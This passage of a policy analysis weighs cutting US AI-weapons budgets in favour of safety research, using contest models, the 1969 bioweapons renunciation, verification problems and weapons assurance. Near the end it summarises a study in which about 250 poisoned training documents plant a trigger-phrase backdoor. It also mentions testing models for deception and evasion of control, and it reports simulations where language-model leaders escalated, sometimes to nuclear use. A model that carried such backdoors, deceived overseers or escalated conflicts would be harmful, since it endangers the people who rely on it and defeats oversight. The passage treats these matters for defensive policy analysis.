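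A cut would have even less effect than these figures suggest, because much of the Pentagon's spending on general models isn't for weapons. A smaller drone budget would leave in place contracts for models that summarise intelligence reports or break into foreign networks. The government could also cut all funding for AI weapons and still build the computing infrastructure for which the Pentagon has requested $46 billion. Of the Pentagon's AI plans, this infrastructure could probably affect general models the most, since it would include the kind of equipment that companies use to train them.

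If AI weapons budgets fell by a few per cent, or even by half, general models would probably find flaws and automate research about as soon as they otherwise would. Premise 3 is therefore weak for the capabilities most clearly connected to the risks in Jones's and Gan's models. Anyone who wants to slow those capabilities would have to act on the companies themselves, for example with the tax on AI chips that Jones suggests.

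### Capabilities that only armed forces want

Military budgets matter more for the parts of an AI weapon that have no large civilian market. How much more depends on the capability.

A drone that finds tanks by itself uses image recognition, which civilian researchers developed largely with ordinary photographs. Its makers can start with freely available software and cheap chips. But they also need pictures of military vehicles taken from above, at night, through smoke and under camouflage, and software that keeps working when the enemy jams the drone's radio and satellite navigation. Few civilian customers would pay for either. A cut in American funding would therefore slow improvements in battlefield reliability more than it would slow basic target recognition, which already exists.

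Swarming depends more heavily on military money. Companies already coordinate warehouse robots and fly hundreds of drones in light shows, but the robots work in a controlled building and the drones usually follow routes planned in advance. An attacking swarm has to divide up targets, replace members that are shot down and keep going when its drones can't communicate. Armed forces are the main customers for swarms that can do all three, so a large and lasting cut in military funding could delay American swarms considerably.

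A weapon's ability to attack without human approval depends less on new technology. If it can already recognise a target and steer towards it, its makers may need only to remove the step in which an operator approves the attack. An army short of money or trained operators might have more reason to remove that step. Testing whether the weapon will attack the right things costs more. A cut that fell mainly on testing could leave the weapon able to attack without approval but make it less reliable. Rules on human approval would do more to limit this capability than the size of the budget would.

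Small cuts would probably have small effects even on swarming, because drone budgets are growing so fast. Suppose Congress cut 8 per cent from the $1 billion for DAWG in the House bill, leaving $920 million. If the office's budget would otherwise have grown evenly from $226 million to $1 billion over a year, it would have reached $920 million about five weeks before the end of the year, so the cut would set spending back by about five weeks. This is only a rough guide to how much later swarms would arrive, since some projects depend on a single test or supplier.

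Moretti's results fit attack drones better than general models, because governments are the drones' main customers. If all government research funding for these drones fell by 8 per cent, companies might also spend about 4 per cent less of their own money. But Ukraine, Russia and China fund these capabilities too, so an American cut would slow American development more than development worldwide.

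The effect also depends on what the Pentagon stops buying. Ordering fewer copies of a finished drone would leave its forces with fewer weapons but wouldn't change what the drone can do, while cancelling the software that lets different drones work together may delay a new capability without changing how many drones it owns. DAWG's published plans don't show whether a cut would reduce drone orders or delay new capabilities. Even production money can speed up development, because manufacturers learn from building and using large numbers of drones. Someone who wanted to slow a particular capability would have to name the programmes to cut instead of taking the same percentage from all of them.

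### What civilian and military AI take from each other

Premise 3 might still hold for general AI if weapons research produced methods that companies then used elsewhere, as happened with driverless cars. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best car covered about seven miles of the 142-mile route. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and a team from Stanford won the $2 million prize. Its leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's self-driving car project. DARPA's races had helped create a group of skilled engineers, and Google then spent far more than the prize money to turn their work into a product.

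Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has a similar origin. The research institute SRI developed some of the ideas behind it in a DARPA programme on software assistants for military staff, then set up a company that Apple bought in 2010. In both cases DARPA's money mattered because few investors were yet willing to risk funding the early work, which companies could later turn into products for civilians.

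Investors now compete to fund general AI, so an extra military dollar is less likely to fund work that wouldn't happen otherwise. Most of the important technology transfers also go from civilian companies to weapons makers, which adopt image recognition, language models and chips developed for civilians. This limits what a cut in weapons spending can achieve, because civilian companies will keep improving those technologies.

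Military work could still help general AI in a few areas. A drone has little electrical power and may lose its connection, so its makers need models that run well on small chips. Better ways to shrink models would also be useful in phones and factory robots, and could make powerful AI harder to control by letting more people run it. Methods for coordinating many drones might also help groups of software agents work together. But phone makers and AI companies have strong reasons of their own to solve these problems, so weapons money probably speeds up some work that would happen anyway.

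### If private investors replaced the money

Critics of cutting public funding for AI weapons argue that private investors would replace the lost money. Such a cut would take almost no money from the development of general models. For weapons, whether investors would make up the loss depends on how long the cut lasts and whether the technology has other customers.

A large weapons company could keep developing drones for a while without government orders. In June 2025 Anduril, which makes the Altius drones, raised $2.5 billion from investors, about 11 times what DAWG received for 2026. But investors gave Anduril that money because they expected armed forces to buy its products. If investors came to believe the American market would stay smaller for years, they would have less reason to invest, unless allied governments promised to buy the drones instead. This fits Moretti's finding that private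 research tends to follow public money.

The history of speech recognition suggests that private money is more likely to replace government funding when a technology has a civilian market. IBM could sell a machine that took dictation, so it had reason to continue after DARPA withdrew. A swarm that destroys air defences has no comparable civilian market. Investors are therefore more likely to keep paying for navigation and image recognition, which have civilian uses, than for attack software.

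The opposite concern is that military demand draws companies into dangerous work they would otherwise avoid. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies, who generally considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its slow and complicated contracts. The largest companies have also become more open to military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. It is unclear whether military contracts motivated these changes, since both companies also spoke of supporting democratic governments and national security.

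The money a company hopes to receive may matter more than what the Pentagon has already spent. The federal AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted could grow to almost 13 times the amount committed so far, and a company deciding whether to set up a defence team will consider that larger sum. Small firms may be more sensitive to it than OpenAI or Google, because they have fewer other customers. In the same data, 87 per cent of companies with federal AI contracts had only one or two such contracts. A credible announcement that the Pentagon would buy fewer autonomous attack systems could therefore change more companies' plans than one would expect from the immediate cut alone.

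A cut in AI weapons funding would mostly affect which products companies build with AI. It probably wouldn't change how quickly the leading companies improve their general models, because civilian customers and investors would still pay for them. For weapons, this effect is one of the better arguments for premise 3, but only if companies believe the cut will last. After a one-year cut followed by another increase, most would have good reason to wait, as Kawaoka's group did during the virus pause.

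### From weapons engineering to safety research

People who work on AI weapons won't necessarily move to safety research when the money does. An engineer who designs drone motors can't easily start studying deception in language models. Myers's results suggest that even scientists in neighbouring fields are expensive to redirect. At his figure of $4 million to change one scientist's subject by 30 per cent, Obernolte's extra $80 million for CAISI would redirect only 20 scientists to that extent.

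AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect than biologists. Myers points out that a single piece of biomedical lab equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a new subject can require different equipment. A machine-learning researcher can often use the same computers and programming tools for safety work. The number of safety papers has grown rapidly, and most come from outside the specialised groups. This suggests that many researchers will work on safety without being paid millions to switch, though publishing one safety paper is a smaller commitment than changing careers.

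Some weapons engineers also have useful skills. People who test whether a targeting system fails in fog know how to look for conditions that its designers didn't expect. Specialists who protect military software from intruders could help protect model weights or fix open-source programs. Both groups would need less retraining than mechanical engineers, and many could start with practical work while more experienced researchers chose the research questions.

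Moving the money also wouldn't necessarily move the engineers. The government could cancel a drone contract and give the money to a university, while the drone engineers found other jobs. If they went to another weapons company, the country would have more safety research, but weapons development would shrink by less than the budget cut. If they went to a company building general models, the cut could even speed up capabilities slightly. A transfer would slow weapons development more if it offered engineers with relevant skills a direct route into testing or security research.

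Myers found that the scientists who pursued the NIH's targeted grants appeared to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost of steering research towards a chosen subject. A safety programme might attract similarly good people if it offered enough money and interesting problems. But the effects of those grants faded within four to five years, so the programme would need to keep funding researchers rather than rely on a single transfer from a weapons budget.

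## Whether a country that spends less on AI weapons becomes less secure

A large and lasting cut in American spending on AI weapons would probably delay swarms and other capabilities that only armed forces buy. That delay would make the country safer if such weapons tend to cause wars and accidents, but less safe if they deter attacks. Premise 4, that the country would not lose more security than it gained, depends on which effect is larger and on what rivals do with their own budgets.

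### The case for AI weapons

A country deters an attack by convincing the enemy that the attack would fail or that the losses would outweigh the gains. Drones can help because a country can own thousands of them and quickly replace those it loses. A Chinese fleet invading Taiwan could plan to sink a few dozen American warships, but would find it much harder to destroy thousands of small drones spread over many islands.

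AI weapons can also be cheap for what they do. The Valkyrie, for example, is an uncrewed aircraft that can fly 3,000 miles and fight alongside crewed jets. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that its American manufacturer, Kratos, says it can build several hundred a year for $2 million to $5 million each. That is less than some missiles cost. A government that cancelled the Valkyrie and kept buying crewed jets would cut some of its cheapest firepower.

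Ukraine and Russia have both used large numbers of loitering munitions, drones that circle an area and then crash into a target. In 2023 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described these drones and the jamming that stops them as critical to the war. He singled out Russia's Lancet, which tracks targets with a computer module from the American company Nvidia, as particularly hard to defend against. Jamming is the main military reason for giving a drone more autonomy, because a drone that can finish its attack alone doesn't need the radio link that the enemy is trying to cut. Such autonomy matters most to a country like Ukraine, which has far fewer potential soldiers than its enemy.

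The 2026 war with Iran supports spending on cheap defences. Iran's Shahed attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while an American Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million. A defender that relies on Patriots can run out of them long before the attacker runs out of drones, so it needs cheap interceptors, and many of these are AI weapons. But a basic Shahed uses no AI and flies to coordinates that its operators set before launch. Both wars are better evidence for the value of cheap drones and interceptors than for the value of weapons that choose their own targets.

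Uncrewed weapons also keep soldiers out of danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who criticise these weapons, accept that reducing casualties is a reasonable aim in itself. They also describe Chinese and Russian programmes that an American cut would not affect. Both countries had said they would begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. China was upgrading its Wing Loong drones to depend less on remote operators, and it had drawn leading universities into AI weapons work.

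The Pentagon has concluded from this that it must move faster. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, signed by Pete Hegseth, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Hegseth ordered officials to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons within hours.

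Others in the defence establishment reason similarly. Annett, in *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, published by the National Defense University, argues that the side that decides faster will have the decisive advantage. In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), which cited Politico.

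Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk in the strategy, so his ranking is a judgement that outsiders can't check. Congress has been more cautious on at least one point. In the 2026 defence policy law, it told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of protecting it from threats such as tampering (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

The argument from speed is also weaker against a modest cut than against a long halt. Taking 8 per cent from DAWG's $1 billion in the House bill would delay its spending by weeks. During a war in which both sides redesign their drones every few weeks, people could die because of that delay. In peacetime, the delay would do harm only if an enemy noticed such a short gap and decided to start a war because of it.

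### How AI weapons could make a country less secure

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that even if autonomous weapons met basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than soldiers would, they would make war more likely, because leaders who send machines instead of soldiers take less political risk when they attack. If wars became twice as common, halving the deaths in each would leave the total unchanged.

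A government that risks fewer soldiers by using AI weapons would face less opposition at home to invading a much weaker country. The weaker side, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between equals, leaders might risk small clashes that they would otherwise avoid, and one of these could grow into a larger war. Better engineering increases the temptation to fight, because the more capable the weapons are, the fewer soldiers a government has to risk.

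This argument is plausible, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't measure the effect, and expected casualties have not always restrained leaders. Russia has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine. Lower casualties also make it easier for a country to defend itself, which should discourage attacks. And if only the United States cut its spending, Russian and Chinese leaders could still fight a war mostly with machines. The argument therefore supports limits on all sides much better than an American cut alone.

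Another worry is that AI systems would escalate a crisis faster than people could stop it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes simulations in which language models played the leaders of rival countries. Disarming improved a country's political stability and its influence abroad, but all the models tended to build up their forces in every scenario, and in some runs they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, and that models with stronger reasoning did no better.

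All these models are now out of date, and a model in a game may behave differently from one that advises a real general. The simulations also tested AI as a commander or adviser, and a government that cut its drone budget could still buy AI for those roles.

Accidents are a more direct concern. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The same mistake over the Taiwan Strait could kill Chinese pilots, and their government might not believe it was a mistake. A weapon that reacts in seconds makes this worse because it leaves no time for a phone call. But spending less doesn't necessarily reduce this risk, because an office with a smaller budget may cut back on testing.

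AI weapons have also already spread widely. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. One of them, the Turkish Kargu-2, can reportedly pick out individuals by facial recognition and has been on the battlefield in Libya. The Lancet uses an Nvidia module, which shows how easily weapons makers can get the parts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect these weapons to become available everywhere and consider restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. An American spending cut could still delay the most advanced swarming software, and therefore its theft or copying by other groups, but it would do little to limit simpler weapons.

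### A contest between two countries

Economists have a simple model for rivalries like this one. It uses the Tullock contest function, which economists first developed to study how groups compete for political favours, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). Each side's chance of winning is its own share of total spending:

chance of winning = own spending / (own spending + rival's spending)

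Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 100, such as control of a disputed sea. A country's expected result is its chance of winning times 100, minus what it spends.

| Country A spends | Country B spends | A's chance | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 25 | 29% | 19 | 46 |
| 23 | 25 | 48% | 24.9 | 27.1 |

When both spend 25, neither can do better by changing its budget alone. One more unit of spending would raise a country's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about what it costs. If both cut to 10, the odds stay even and each is 15 better off. If only A cuts to 10, it saves 15, but its chance of winning falls to 29 per cent, leaving it about 6 worse off.

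A joint cut is hard to keep for the same reason. Once both spend 10, a country that secretly raises its spending to 22 improves its result from 40 to almost 47, while its rival, still spending 10, drops to about 21. Each government knows the other faces this temptation, and fear of being cheated may be enough to keep both at 25.

The waste grows when more countries compete. With a third equal competitor, total spending in this model rises from 50 to 67, although the prize is no larger. *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) has the same result in a more elaborate contest, where all arms spending is pure waste and the total grows with the number of sides.

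The last row of the table matters most for the proposals in Washington, because it represents an 8 per cent cut by one country. Country A saves 2 and loses slightly more than 2 in expected winnings, so its result falls by less than 0.1. A country that already spends the best amount for itself loses almost nothing from a small cut, because its last few dollars were worth barely more than they cost. It loses much more from a deep cut, which also removes spending that was worth far more than it cost.

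### Research that both sides can use

In a contest between two countries, weapons spending helps one only by hurting the other. But some safety research is a public good. If an American laboratory publishes a way to detect hidden faults in AI models, Chinese laboratories can use it too without taking anything away from Americans. Their using it may even protect Americans, since an AI disaster that starts in China could reach the United States.

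Suppose that A moves 2 of its 25 from weapons to research, and that the research reduces a danger to both countries by an amount worth 3 to each. A loses 2.1 in the contest and gains 3 from the research, for a net gain of 0.9. B gains more, 2.1 from its improved odds and 3 from the research, without spending anything on the research itself. If B makes the same transfer, the odds return to even and each country ends up 6 better off than at the start.

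In this model, a small transfer pays for itself if the research is worth only about 4 per cent more to the country than it costs. But a government that cares about its lead over its rival will dislike a policy that helps the rival more, even if its own country also gains. Each government, like each AI company, would also rather let others pay for the research.

Not all safety and security research is shared in this way. The best defences for American model weights protect the United States partly by keeping China from stealing the models, so they strengthen one side, as weapons do. Research that makes models follow orders better could help a rival's army if its officers read it. A rival could also stop funding its own safety research and spend the savings on weapons. A government worried about this could publish the work that mainly prevents accidents, such as tests for hidden faults, and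 keep secret some of its methods for military use.

### Where the contest model fails

In the model, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses a more flexible version that raises each side's spending to a power before comparing them. If the power is 2, a side that spends 10 against 25 has a 14 per cent chance instead of 29, because being ahead brings a disproportionate advantage. If the power is one half, its chance is 39 per cent. Nobody knows which power would fit a future war, but swarms might be closer to the first case if a large one can overwhelm defences that would stop a small one, and to the second if a modest number of cheap drones is enough to make an invasion fail.

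Spending on attack and spending on defence may not be equally effective either. In a model of cybersecurity, *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) divides the effect of one more unit of attacking AI by the effect of one more unit of defending AI. A ratio below 1 means defence has the advantage. That advantage can shrink as the defender spends more, because the defender's investment can make further attacks more productive. If a similar ratio for drones is below 1, a government would lose less security by cutting attack drones than by cutting interceptors, although the table treats the two cuts as the same.

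AI weapons are also only part of a country's defence. Congress's latest policy bill covers $1.141 trillion, and $80 million is about 0.007 per cent of that. If a country's odds of winning depended on its total military spending, moving $80 million would have no detectable effect. AI weapons may matter out of proportion to their share of the budget, but the United States would still have its submarines, aircraft and nuclear missiles. A country that can already deter an attack by threatening unacceptable losses also gains little from raising its chance of winning further.

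The model's most serious fault is that weapons affect who wins a war but not whether one happens. Suppose that going back to 22 also adds a risk of accidental war, which lowers the country's payoff by 8. Cheating then brings it about 39, compared with 40 for keeping the agreement, so it would rather keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other side to do the same. Political scientists call this a trust dilemma, and according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), it is a relatively common form of arms race. So if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right about the dangers of AI weapons, a joint cut should be easier to keep than in the simple contest model. But it is hard to convince each government that its rival sees the dangers in the same way.

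### What followed the end of America's biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons. No agreement required this, and no other country had promised to do the same. The American programme was capable. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), the military had accepted seven agents for use, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons a month. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

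Part of the programme then became civilian research. In October 1971 Nixon ordered the Army to give up 68 acres and 67 buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the weapons research, for a cancer laboratory, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About NCI Frederick*. In *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick*, he invited scientists from all over the world, including the Soviet Union, to what had been one of the country's most secret sites. Supporters of moving money to AI safety likewise hope to turn weapons research into public goods.

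The buildings were ready at once, but a good research programme took years to develop. A private contractor, Litton Bionetics, ran the laboratory for the government, and its first 15 employees began work on 26 June 1972, according to NCI Frederick's *Echoes from the Past*. The weapons-era laboratories were due to close that month. An outside committee later reviewed the centre, which by then had a $10 million contract. The committee wanted at least a fifth of the budget to go to basic research under a much stronger scientific leader, according to The Cancer Letter's *Frederick Center Should Have Top Scientist As Director*. About 2,700 people now work on the campus.

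Fort Detrick is only a partial example of reallocation. Nixon's campaign against cancer, announced separately in January 1971, needed laboratories, and the end of the weapons programme made some available. The U.S. Army also continued defensive biological research at the base, so the country could still study weapons an enemy might use.

The Soviet Union did not give up its own biological weapons. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text. They removed Britain's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspections, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme. The Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty when it took effect in March 1975.

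The Soviet Union hid the new programme behind a civilian biotechnology organisation called Biopreparat. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 in the Ministry of Defence's own facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) also gives a total of 65,000. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people.

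In the simple contest, the opposite would have happened, because a token Soviet programme would have been enough to beat an American budget of zero. According to Davis, Soviet officials didn't believe that the United States would be so foolish as to abandon its weapons. American agencies had given them reason to doubt it by telling them through a double agent, until 1971, that a secret American programme continued.

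Historians disagree about how much that deception mattered. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg, who had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and weapons officials. The Soviets had also begun working on biological weapons in 1928, long before the United States had a programme. This makes it hard to blame Nixon's decision for the expansion, though his decision clearly didn't prevent it.

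The decision also may not have made the United States much less secure. Leitenberg found that Soviet bombers carrying biological weapons could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Europe and China would have been the likely targets. Davis wrote in 1999 that the Soviets had long-range missiles ready to carry plague, but in 2014 Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. Throughout this period, the United States could have answered any attack with nuclear weapons.

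The greater harm came from the West giving up its own expertise and intelligence work. Davis, a former British defence intelligence specialist, writes that governments transferred or retired their experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Even after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. Western governments began to press Moscow to end the programme only after a Soviet laboratory director defected in 1989.

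AI weapons would be harder to give up than biological weapons, which the United States could give up without losing anything it used in battle. Ukraine and Russia use drones every day, and nuclear threats don't stop a drone from destroying a tank. Giving up one kind of AI weapon that adds little to the rest, such as a drone that hunts individual people without human approval, would be closer to giving up biological weapons. The country would still have to pay for defences against that weapon and for intelligence on who else was building it.

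### Cuts without an agreement

A small cut by the United States alone, such as $80 million from DAWG, would probably do little harm to its security. In the contest model, research worth slightly more than its cost would make up for the loss. The risk depends mostly on what the Pentagon gives up. Fewer interceptors could leave a base or a city exposed within months, while one fewer experimental attack drone might make no difference for years.

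A deep cut would be riskier than a small one. If the United States halved its spending on AI weapons for several years, China and Russia would have little reason to do the same, and their forces would gain experience that American forces lacked. The safety research would have to be worth much more to make up for that disadvantage, and the safety field might struggle to spend the money well when it arrived.

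Supporters of a unilateral cut can reply that it might encourage other countries to cut too. Davis acknowledges that Nixon's decision helped advance the 1972 treaty, which still bans biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and still expanded its programme. A government should make only those unilateral cuts it would accept even if no other country followed.

### Matched cuts

If the United States and China cut spending on AI weapons together, neither has to fall behind, and in the model both could gain a great deal. They would first have to agree on what to count, since neither publishes a total for AI weapons. Either government could also meet a spending target by moving a project to another budget line.

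Whether a country benefits from cheating therefore depends heavily on how long the cheating stays hidden. In the model, a country that secretly returns to spending 22 gains almost 7 a year. If its rival finds out and both go back to spending 25, each is 15 a year worse off than under the agreement, so the country loses more in one year of that than it gained from a year of cheating. It would do much better if it cheated unnoticed from 1975 to 1989, as the Soviet Union largely did with biological weapons.

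The UN talks are a long way from such a deal. On 21 November 2026, members of the convention on conventional weapons agreed to work out a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that the decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Some formal meetings that week were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

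Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook immediately, but the proposal failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some observers now want a process outside the convention, which could let willing countries act without Russia's consent. But a treaty without the main military powers would do little to make it safe for any of those powers to cut spending on AI weapons.

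These talks are about what weapons may do and how much control people must keep over them, so even a strong treaty wouldn't require matched budget cuts. A country could accept a rule that an operator must approve every strike and still double its spending on drones. Such a rule could reduce the risk of accidents, which would be worthwhile, but it would not free any money for research.

### Cuts that inspectors could check

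The 1972 treaty lacked verification. Nuclear agreements did better because inspectors had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads emitted.

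Autonomy has no such signature. Inspectors could count drones, but a software update, even one installed after the inspection, could turn a remotely operated drone into one that picks its own targets. Fujimoto and Benz hoped that interpretability research might one day help by showing what a neural network will do, but concluded that its methods are not yet mature enough to provide evidence that experts would generally accept. They also noted that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change during negotiations.

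The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control treaties often fail because proving compliance reveals military secrets. For example, inspecting a swarm's code to check that it waits for human approval could show a rival how to defeat the swarm. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the problem is worst when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones and when armies and companies use it everywhere. Both are true of AI, so a general agreement on military AI is unlikely to succeed.

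Limits on training the most powerful general models have better prospects, because that training requires large computing centres. A country could keep those centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about its forces. This favours limiting the training of general models rather than drone budgets. It would also do more to slow dangerous capabilities, since general models depend little on weapons money.

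Some limits on weapons may also be practical. Large uncrewed aircraft and ships are easier to count than small drones, and satellites can observe the bases and test ranges they need. But arms control is weakening even for nuclear weapons, for which verification methods already exist. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Fujimoto and Benz therefore suspect that it is too early for arms control on AI and point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce mistakes through openness rather than limit arsenals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to disclose where they deploy autonomous weapons, how independent the weapons are and what happened when they were used. Such reports would give rivals fewer reasons to assume the worst, although they would not make a cut in spending on AI weapons verifiable.

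Verification is also a research problem, and a cheap one to start on. Ten projects at the Alignment Project's average grant of $600,000 would cost $6 million, less than a tenth of the $80 million that an 8 per cent cut to DAWG would free. If they produced a reliable way to check how a weapon's software behaves without revealing how it works, the United States and China could consider much larger cuts than either can safely make alone.

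## Safety research inside military AI programmes

A government can also make military AI safer without cutting its weapons budget, by spending part of that budget on assurance, which means testing whether a weapon works as intended. This requires no agreement with China and gives up few weapons, but it addresses only part of the case for moving money to safety research, because most of the budget still buys better weapons.

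### What assurance of an AI weapon involves

A model that recognises targets is usually most reliable on images like those it was trained on. Testers therefore have to fly a drone over terrain and in weather missing from the training data, and count the model's mistakes.

To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, because a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At an assumed $5,000 a flight, those trials would cost about $15 million, and the result would hold only for the conditions tested. Simulated flights are much cheaper, but a simulator includes only the conditions its designers thought of. A software update can also make earlier results unreliable, which is a problem for an office like DAWG,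 whose drone designs may change within weeks.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the weapon. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA experiment in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people while Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. An enemy would look for such weaknesses, so assurance includes paying a "red team" to look for them first.

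Testers have to study the operators too. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That doesn't mean they need manual control, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. A commander can assess an area, decide to launch a weapon there and leave the rest to the machine. Even close supervision can fail if people trust a wrong warning. Patriot batteries had human crews when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A useful test measures how often operators notice a wrong target in the few seconds they would have.

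The last part is protection from tampering. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A weapon with a fault like this could pass every test that lacked the trigger. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) warns that insiders as well as foreign enemies could plant such faults, so testers need to know where a model's data came from and who could change it.

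### A review that officials can waive

Directive 3000.09 requires two rounds of approval for most autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The head of policy, the vice chairman and the head of acquisition must then approve it before anyone uses it in operations. If the military need is urgent, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

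Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. The 2024 defence law requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 law requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the 2026 law, the Pentagon must also notify Congress in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that officials don't have to send another notice when they extend a waiver, so a waiver could last for years without attracting attention.

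None of these rules lets Congress stop a waiver, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive itself. In June 2026 President Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update it. Even copying the review into law word for word would at least protect it from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can't waive legal requirements.

### Committees, contests and a shrinking test office

The 2026 law also created two bodies to oversee the Pentagon's AI. One is a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, and companies will have released many newer models by then. The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. A swarm flown by one small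 unit could fall outside the required assessments even if it could kill many people.

The other body is the AI Futures Steering Committee, which is supposed to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services, according to DefenseScoop (2025). It must propose ways for people to stay in charge of advanced systems and override them. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

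Other parts of the law could help with research. One lets the Pentagon set up national security AI institutes at outside organisations, where scientists could build test ranges for military models. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments to the 2027 bill, requests a report on the Pentagon's plan to create such an institute. Other provisions of the law require rules against data poisoning, theft and tampering. Apollo Research wants the Pentagon to go further and use its existing weapons tests to check whether models deceive their users or evade control, with failure limits agreed in advance. Apollo tests models for this behaviour, so it would probably benefit from such a rule, but the Pentagon would need outside help to learn these methods.

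DARPA has funded more of the underlying science. In 2018 it announced more than $2 billion over five years for its AI Next campaign, which included work on making AI more robust, though most of the money went to other AI research. A programme from that period, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, studied attacks that fool image recognition and other models, and released its testing tools to the public. A newer one, SABER, is building a red team to attack the AI in battlefield systems.

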